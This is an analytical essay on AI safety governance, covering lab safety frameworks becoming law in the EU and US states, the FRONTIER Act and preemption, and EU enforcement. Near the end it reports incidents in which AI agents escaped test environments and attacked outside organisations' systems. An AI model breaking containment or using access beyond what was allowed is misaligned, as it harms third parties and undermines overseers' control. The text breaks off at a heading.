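Fishermen can watch their catches shrink over several seasons and tighten the rules before the stock collapses. But AI can cause harm in minutes, or have a fault that nobody notices for months. On this view, the record of fisheries is weak evidence of whether local groups could keep AI safe.

The contrast is real but somewhat exaggerated. Groundwater is also invisible, and Cox and colleagues describe a community that measured its own supply and was better prepared than one that relied on several outside authorities for information. Of four American oyster fisheries, the two that formally assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. In both examples, people had to measure the damage to see it.

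The better reply comes from nuclear power, where meltdowns are both sudden and rare. INPO tracked automatic shutdowns and radiation doses rather than waiting for meltdowns, and its inspectors watched crews handle simulated emergencies. A hospital network could similarly track near misses, such as urgent messages that its AI assistant filed as routine but a nurse caught in time.

Learning from near misses works only if people know which warning signs matter and act on them. Nuclear engineers worked with similar reactors and understood well how a core overheats, yet managers at the Davis-Besse plant put off the inspections that would have revealed the corrosion. AI developers agree less about which small failures come before a large one, so their near misses are harder to interpret.

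Centralised organisations can also prevent sudden disasters. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a certification system called SUBSAFE, and by the time of the oil spill commission's report it had lost no certified submarine. Although the Navy is highly centralised, the managers responsible for cost and schedule could choose only from designs that a separate technical authority had approved, and a third body enforced the safety rules.

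SUBSAFE, INPO and Responsible Care all began after a disaster. The damage, though terrible at Bhopal, was limited, so each industry could study what had gone wrong and rebuild its rules. AI developers cannot count on being able to do the same after a failure that spreads too far to contain.

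## How company safety policies became law

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier models, began writing safety rules before any disaster, whereas the nuclear and chemical industries wrote their common rules after disasters. In 2023 a few AI companies published plans for handling severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Within three years the European Union and three American states had turned versions of that practice into law. This is probably the best test in AI of whether rules made locally can be adopted at higher levels.

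The rule requires a developer to publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks. Some early plans also included a stricter promise to stop developing or releasing models if the necessary safeguards were not ready. As the rule moved from company policy into law, lawmakers added incident reports, audits and fines, but the promise to stop mostly disappeared.

### Promises without penalties

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these plans in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work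 fell behind.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that lawmakers would later draw on it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) review of the policy's first two and a half years.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, also covered a situation that could easily arise in a competitive industry, in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

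Governments took up the idea in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set in advance. Many more companies had now made the promise to stop, but no government could punish them for breaking it. Williams and Freund counted only 12 companies with safety frameworks in early 2026, a year after the deadline, so at least four of the signatories had apparently not produced one.

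### From promise to duty

The EU was the first to make the rule binding. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and send it to the European Commission, though the public may see only a summary. They also report serious incidents to the Commission.

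The code also kept a form of the promise to stop. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it writes its own criteria for "acceptable". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

American states found it harder to enact a duty to stop. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year he signed SB 53, a milder law with neither requirement. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and release a report on each powerful new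 model. The law also protects whistleblowers, and a violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that these requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did.

New York followed a similar path with its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The legislature's 2025 version banned the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's amended *RAISE Act* replaces the original article, removes the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

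In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to adopt the rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template, to which Illinois added a required audit by an independent third party. The audits start in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois that the state's lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Once a developer publishes a safety plan to comply with one state's law, people in other states can read it too, so these laws have effects well beyond the states that passed them.

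All three laws work largely by requiring developers to follow their own safety plans. If a company writes that, before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can help people make bioweapons, then skipping the test would break the law, but not if the company had written only that it would consider testing. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to promise less.

This already seems to be happening. Anthropic now keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls that framework weaker than the company's main policy and objects that it contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. If he is right, the law enforces weaker promises than the ones Anthropic makes voluntarily.

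### A federal bill that checks the plan itself

In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would partly close this gap. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the developer's size.

Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), every such developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. "Large" developers, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check whether they had done so. The developer and the auditor could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer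 could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

"Very large" developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would face a stricter check. At least every six months, a government-licensed verifier would have to judge whether their plans are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, since a very profitable or useful model could pass despite carrying a great deal of risk. But the verifier would apply it rather than the company, and the Commerce Department would also set minimum contents for every framework.

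The bill would also let the government stop development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Other violations could cost $1 million per day, so a company that ignored the main rule for a year would risk $365 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company like Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026.

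The bill has not passed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking it to widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

### The White House Accord

Meanwhile the Trump administration chose a lighter approach. On 29 September 2026 the president and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The Accord has four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. It creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies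 should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to have met. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, so the six companies could hire six auditors who measure different things. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might in time make the audits comparable.

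| Step | Who adopted it | What became binding | Largest penalty | What dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company policies, 2023 | Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Nothing | None | Starting point, including Anthropic's promise to pause |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Nothing | None | Nothing; companies still promised to stop |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Most leading developers, but not Meta | The AI Act's duties to assess and reduce severe risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Full publication; a summary can be enough |
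| SB 53, 2025 | California | Publish a plan, follow it, report incidents | $1 million per violation | SB 1047's audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models |
| RAISE Act, signed 2025, amended 2026 | New York | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | The original ban on release and most of the fines |
| SB 315, 2026 | Illinois | Much the same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Little; it follows the same template |
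| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Nobody yet; it is a bill | Would add licensed verifiers and emergency orders | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Companies' own promises to pause |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Nothing | None | Public safety plans, incident reports and fines |

Publication, incident reports and audits take up staff time and sometimes embarrass a company, but they leave it free to release its model on the day it planned. A duty to stop can make it lose its lead over rivals. Companies therefore had much more reason to fight the duty to stop, and each had a respectable argument for not accepting it alone.

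### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic made that argument openly in February 2026, when it replaced its policy with a third version that no longer promised to pause. Its main reason was that if one company stops while others carry on, the less careful ones take the lead, and the company that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

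Anthropic gave other reasons too. The danger thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also said that the US government had lost interest in safety rules and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

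The argument from competition is serious, but it assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, which its critics deny. The argument from vague thresholds seems to me a weaker reason for dropping the promise. If a company cannot tell whether its model has become dangerous, that is a better reason to let someone else judge than to remove the consequence.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added more disclosure. It now publishes a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public but not binding. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred an honest statement to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that rivals would copy the retreat without the extra disclosure,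 and that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself, since outside review applies only in narrow circumstances.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic unsafe and accused it of undercutting its own pledges while racing to build self-improving AI. The statement also accused the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). More than 1,000 people have now signed the statement, according to the Center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center also alleges Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

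The signatories are right that the pledge helped Anthropic's reputation and that the company then withdrew it. It is harder to say whether keeping the pledge would have made anyone safer, because with its wide exception for reckless rivals it might never have stopped anything.

Some companies have since slowed down, though no promise obliged them to. OpenAI said in September that it had paused training of its most advanced models. In October, Anthropic disclosed in its share listing filing that it had recently decided to delay training a new model. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the delay at six weeks or more and asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one, which is a fair complaint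 about any pause that a company declares for itself.

### Did lawmakers learn from the companies or copy them?

On one reading, this history shows local experimentation working as its defenders hope. Companies tried out safety frameworks and found that publishing and following them was practical, so lawmakers did not have to start from guesswork. Lawmakers then added what the companies had left out, such as fines, deadlines and protection for whistleblowers. The failures were useful too, because Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds suggests that writing fixed ones into a statute is risky.

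The other reading is that companies wrote the rules they would later have to obey. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 supports this, since a law that formalises existing practice requires little change from companies that already follow it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill, which leaked. Zvi judged it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and Calvin thought the draft would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

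Critics accuse Anthropic of self-interest from opposite directions. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of scaring people to capture regulators, according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). The Center for AI Safety accuses it of weakening rules. Both could be partly right if Anthropic welcomes rules it already meets and resists stricter ones. But Anthropic has told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting are no longer enough for the most powerful systems, and it is now pushing states for tougher laws. Neither accusation fits these actions very well.

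Several kinds of evidence would help separate the two readings, including whether anybody had tried a provision before lawmakers dropped it. If lawmakers were learning from experience, they should mostly have dropped provisions that had failed in practice. But the bans on releasing unreasonably risky models never took effect, because California's governor vetoed one and New York removed the other beforehand. Anthropic's review of its own policy describes no occasion when the company acted on its promise to pause. On this point, the evidence fits the second reading better.

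Drafting records, such as letters, meeting logs and marked-up bills, would be more direct evidence. They could show whether lawmakers dropped a clause because a company asked them to or because someone gave a reason to think it wouldn't work. The most telling cases would be clauses that lawmakers kept even though all the large developers opposed them. Illinois's audits are a possible example, but they may not qualify because at least one developer favoured going beyond self-reporting.

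Comparing company behaviour before and after the laws would also help. SB 53 added something if developers tested more, delayed releases or hired more safety staff once it applied to them, but less than it seems to if they merely split their policies into an ambitious voluntary document and a minimal legal one. Researchers could check the published frameworks now, but much of the other behaviour isn't public and may have to be checked after the first audit reports come out.

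Finally, if lawmakers are learning, we would expect them to change their rules after new failures. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act looks like an example. During 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing, and her new version would reportedly widen incident reporting. If Congress passes something like it, lawmakers will have learned at least as much from the companies' accidents as from their policies.

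On either reading, the "local" groups in this history were the developers, which are close to the technology but not to the people a catastrophic failure would hurt. The history is good evidence that governments can adopt rules written by companies, but much weaker evidence that they would do the same for a hospital, a union or a town, because these groups had neither a finished framework that governments wanted to copy nor lobbyists to press for it.

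## How the United States and the European Union divide authority over AI

California, New York and Illinois wrote the main American safety rules for companies that develop frontier models, because Congress has passed no such law. Congress could still set a minimum standard that leaves stricter state rules in force, or it could preempt those stricter rules. Some proposals since 2025 would have preempted state rules without setting a federal standard. The European Union (EU) has largely settled how to divide authority among its institutions and its 27 member countries. It writes most of the rules centrally and shares enforcement with national governments.

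### From a moratorium to a floor

The first serious attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters put into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Opponents had argued that such a ban would replace state laws "with nothing", in the words of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, and could even block lawsuits by people injured by AI systems. Alvarez (2025) reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that by November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill.

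President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so this one relied on lawsuits and federal funding. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the attorney general was to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify state laws that conflict with national policy and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

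In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the order could not do. Its framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide where data centres go, and choose which AI tools to buy for their own use, the Associated Press reported.

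Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned part of this into a draft bill in June. For three years, unless Congress renewed the ban, it would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft was harmful overall.

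The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, has a narrower clause. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Unlike the June draft, it would probably leave in place a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. But the ban has no expiry date.

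On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

### What Section 9 would leave to the states

Section 9 as introduced would still let states regulate the people and organisations that use AI, as long as the rules put no duties on developers about how they build and release models. States could also protect minors, set rules for their own use of AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. A state could therefore require a nurse to confirm the ratings of a hospital's triage assistant, but could not order an outside audit of the base model's catastrophic risks.

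The boundary is less clear for incident reports. The bill's reporting duties apply only to developers of frontier models. But Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, and its ban covers state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". Suppose the triage vendor has trained its own small model, and a state wants it to report every heart attack the assistant misses. The vendor would owe no reports under the federal law, yet Section 9 might stop the state from requiring them. The state could ask the hospitals instead, but they know less about why the assistant failed. A court might read the ban more narrowly, since the heading of that part of the bill refers to "frontier AI", but Congress could fix the problem more reliably by rewriting the definition.

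The bill would centralise rule-making much more than enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive audit reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules. If the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. In a document about the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes this arrangement as one standard with several enforcers, which means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". This would guard against a lax administration, but it would not help if the federal standard were too weak, because state attorneys general could enforce only what it required.

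### Colorado changes its law before a court rules

In 2024 Colorado passed an AI Act meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about hiring, medical care and other important matters. The executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), singled out the act, arguing that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court.

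No court ruled on their claims. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Federal pressure was only part of the reason Colorado replaced its act. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, and the state had already postponed it in 2025, months before the executive order. But the lawsuits probably weakened the position of the act's defenders, who had to weigh a milder law against one that a judge might strike down. Because the original act never took effect, nobody learned whether its testing requirements would have reduced discrimination or only added paperwork.

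The White House also helped stop a bill in Utah, where Republican Doug Fiefia had proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February, it wrote to the state Senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in the June primary and won 69.5% of the vote.

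Outside pressure does not always work. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year after an industry group had asked for a veto. But Colorado and Utah gave way to such pressure while keeping their full legal authority. A federal floor would not prevent this, since it protects only the laws that states pass.

### Laboratories, patchworks and $600 billion

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in Washington on 1 December at which he said that states had acted because Congress had not. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. His own bill dealt with frontier models, so he evidently does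 not think states should wait for Congress even on catastrophic risks.

The argument for treating states as laboratories is stronger where their laws vary. State laws on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes vary much more than the three on frontier models, which are close copies of one another. The most interesting difference among those three is Illinois's requirement for outside audits, which starts in 2028. If Congress passed Section 9 before then without changing it, that experiment would end before producing any results, although the FRONTIER Act has audits of its own.

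The case for a single standard comes mainly from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Its president, Matt Schruers, points to state laws that require websites to check their users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He adds that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses find it hardest to keep up and may withdraw from states where complying is difficult. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

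CCIA also estimates, in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws*, that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government from 2026 to 2035. Only $39 billion of this would come from cheaper government purchasing. The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, assuming that companies would adopt AI faster without state rules and become more productive as a result. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so the estimate implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output over the decade. Nobody has observed state AI laws costing the economy anything close to that much, and the adoption and productivity assumptions are CCIA's own.

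The $600 billion figure is also very sensitive to those assumptions. In another analysis for CCIA, its chief economist Wagener put the ten-year benefit at no more than $269 billion, with $65 billion from purchasing and up to $204 billion from taxes. This purchasing estimate is higher than the one in the $600 billion figure, and the tax estimate is less than half as large.

More importantly, the projected $600 billion in savings is for a ten-year pause on state AI rules, as S&P Global (2025) notes. Section 9 would displace only a few kinds of rule, mostly for a handful of very large developers, so it could produce almost none of those savings. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. They may well have reason to, but their worry is relevant to laws like Colorado's, because the laws on frontier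 models do not apply to them.

Defenders of state laws also dispute the comparison. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues that the alternative to a patchwork is "essentially zero enduring federal AI law", not a coherent federal law. This fairly described the moratorium. It is a weaker objection to the FRONTIER Act, which would impose duties at least as demanding as those in state laws, but Congress has not passed that bill.

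EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to find the strongest protections in any state and match them nationally. Courts could then settle direct conflicts, where a company cannot obey both laws. This would give the industry much of the consistency it wants, since states would have less reason to add their own rules. But a state's strongest rule may also be its least tested. In 2025, for example, no company had yet had to follow Colorado's original act, so copying it then would have imposed an untested law on the whole country.

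### Who decides which law is "more protective"?

Two laws are easy to compare when they differ only in degree. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than California's 15 days, and a state's 24-hour deadline would be stricter still. A developer could satisfy all three by reporting within 24 hours.

But laws often differ in kind. The FRONTIER Act lets developers black out parts of an audit report to protect cybersecurity or public safety. If a state required them to publish the whole report, researchers could check whether the auditor had tested the right things, but attackers could also read where the model's defences had failed. EPIC might well call the state's law more protective, while the developer would also appeal to protection and call the law dangerous.

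The outcome can also depend on whether a judge compares state and federal law clause by clause or as a whole. Suppose a state law requires faster reporting than the federal law but defines incidents more narrowly and sets smaller fines. The faster deadline would survive a clause-by-clause comparison, but the entire state law might fall if the judge compared the laws as wholes. A company with good lawyers would ask for whichever method removed the clause it disliked.

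Courts could make these decisions, but they would take years, and different courts might disagree in the meantime. The Commerce Department would be faster, but the federal government would then be judging the limits of its own power. Executive Order 14365 also requires the department to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy. States could certify their own laws, but they would rarely find them too weak.

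American law on car pollution offers a compromise. Under the Clean Air Act, California may set its own emission standards if it determines that they are at least as protective overall as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver unless it finds that this determination was arbitrary, that California has no compelling need for its own standards, or that they conflict with other parts of the act. The state therefore judges first, and the federal government needs grounds to refuse. Hung (2026), a law article on AI preemption, also discusses federal baselines together with waivers.

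But the waivers have not been secure. The first Trump administration withdrew one in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and in June 2025 Trump signed resolutions from Congress that revoked several. A waiver for AI laws would be safer if the statute let the federal government refuse it only on evidence and by a deadline, and kept the state's law in force until a court had ruled, although Congress could still change the statute.

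A federal floor would also leave the industry with much of the patchwork it complains about, because fifty states could still add different rules. The strictest state's rules about models would often apply nationwide in practice, since a developer trains one model for the whole country. People who want stronger rules would welcome this, but it would let voters in Illinois settle a question for people in Texas, which is awkward for anyone who defends state laws as self-government.

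### Europe's central rules and divided enforcement

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state, and national parliaments generally cannot add stricter requirements for the systems it covers. They can still pass tougher laws in some areas, such as worker protection and the use of remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition.

The Act divides enforcement between two levels. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose models. National authorities oversee most of the products and uses built on those models. If a company in Spain sells hiring software that runs on an American base model, a Spanish authority supervises the software and the AI Office supervises the model. If the Spanish authority cannot get information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

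National authorities can also escalate cases. If an authority finds that a product breaks the rules and the company does nothing, it can restrict the product in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other countries. If nobody objects within three months, the restriction stands and the other countries must act too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides. Trahan's published summary has no comparable procedure for disputes over which law is more protective.

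Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or hire experts to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it, and impose fines.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, moved more supervision to the EU level. When one company makes both a model and the product built on it, the AI Office now supervises the product as well. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including policing, border control, courts and banks.

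This change removes some duplication, because a company with one integrated product no longer has to explain the same model to many authorities. But if the American company in the example started selling its own hiring software in Spain, the AI Office would supervise that product while the Spanish authority supervised its competitor's, even though both ran on the same model and might reject the same applicants. The two supervisors would have to compare complaints regularly to notice a shared fault.

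The national half of this system is less ready than the central half. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The authorities also need staff who can examine AI systems, which is harder to arrange than naming an authority. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, national authorities can enforce other parts of the Act, such as its bans on certain practices, but not the rules that matter most for a hospital or an employer.

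### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's first big test comes from the summer's incidents, in which AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that a testing partner had mistakenly given Claude real internet access.

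On 9 October the Commission met its panel of scientific experts, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, their outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is still assessing the replies, and it has not penalised anyone.

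The case could fail because the AI Act exempts some research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. On that reading, the law would apply only after containment had failed. Bloomberg's sources describe a broader theory, in which the incidents could show that the companies had assessed their risks badly during internal research. This theory would be much more useful for safety, since it would give the Commission a reason to check the test environment before anything escapes, but it also seems more open to challenge in court.

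Either way, this work belongs at the EU level, since 27 national inquiries into the same models would mostly duplicate one another. But central enforcement gives foreign governments a single target for pressure. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and a formal case would test whether the Commission can withstand such pressure better than Colorado did.

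### Does either system follow the subsidiarity test?

The table compares the two systems by function, with the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it.

| Function | United States now | United States under the FRONTIER Act | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making rules | States, for both developers and users | Congress for catastrophic risks from frontier models; states for most uses | Mostly central, for both models and uses |
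| Testing | Mainly the companies; outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Private auditors, and verifiers whom the Commerce Department licenses | Companies first; the Commission can test models itself |
| Monitoring | Each state receives its own incident reports | Commerce Department, which can share with state attorneys general | AI Office for models; national authorities for most products |
| Enforcing | States | Federal and state attorneys general; Commerce can suspend a model | Commission for models; national authorities for most products |
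| Repairing harm | Mostly state law | Mostly state law, but licensed verifiers have broad immunity | Mostly national courts |

American law has no equivalent of the EU's subsidiarity test. Congress can preempt state laws on interstate commerce without first showing that the states are regulating badly. The 2025 moratorium would have failed such a test because it would have taken a task from the states without giving it to anyone else.

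The FRONTIER Act would do better. No state can order a developer to suspend a dangerous model nationwide, so the emergency powers plausibly belong with the federal government. So does the licensing of verifiers, who need rare expertise. AI development crosses state borders, as the White House says, which supports having a federal rule but not forbidding stricter state ones. Under proportionality, that ceiling would need a separate reason, such as evidence that state audits interfere with federal ones. Trahan's floor needs no such reason, so it is the closest of the American proposals to subsidiarity.

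The EU's enforcement fits the test fairly well, since the EU supervises models centrally and leaves most uses to authorities that know the local hospitals and employers. Its rule-making passes mainly because the Act's stated aim is a single market with the same rules everywhere, which only the EU can achieve. A country that wanted stricter testing of hiring software would have to persuade the other members to change the Act.

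National authorities have been slow to start, and a government that never staffs its authority strengthens the case for moving the work to the Commission. The Commission could ask why a national authority is failing before taking over its work. If the authority lacks people or money, shared experts and training may fix the problem while leaving the decision with the authority.

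## Why many separate systems may survive what a single one does not

Europe's national AI authorities were slow to start, a typical drawback of dividing work among many bodies. Defenders of local governance accept such drawbacks partly because they think one fault, attack or bad decision is less likely to harm everyone at once when several groups each run, check and repair their own AI systems than when a single body does this for all of them.

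The case for many separate systems combines four ideas. Suppose a region has five hospitals, each with its own triage assistant. If one assistant crashes, the other four keep working, so the region has no single point of failure. If one assistant starts giving dangerous advice, the damage stays within that hospital. Staff at a children's hospital may detect a fault that never shows up in adults. And if the hospitals set up their assistants differently, they can compare results and learn which settings work best.

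A region can have some of these advantages without the others. Five hospitals that share no information contain damage well but learn nothing from one another. If they all write to the same live database, they learn quickly, but a false entry reaches all of them.

### Strong links inside, weak links between

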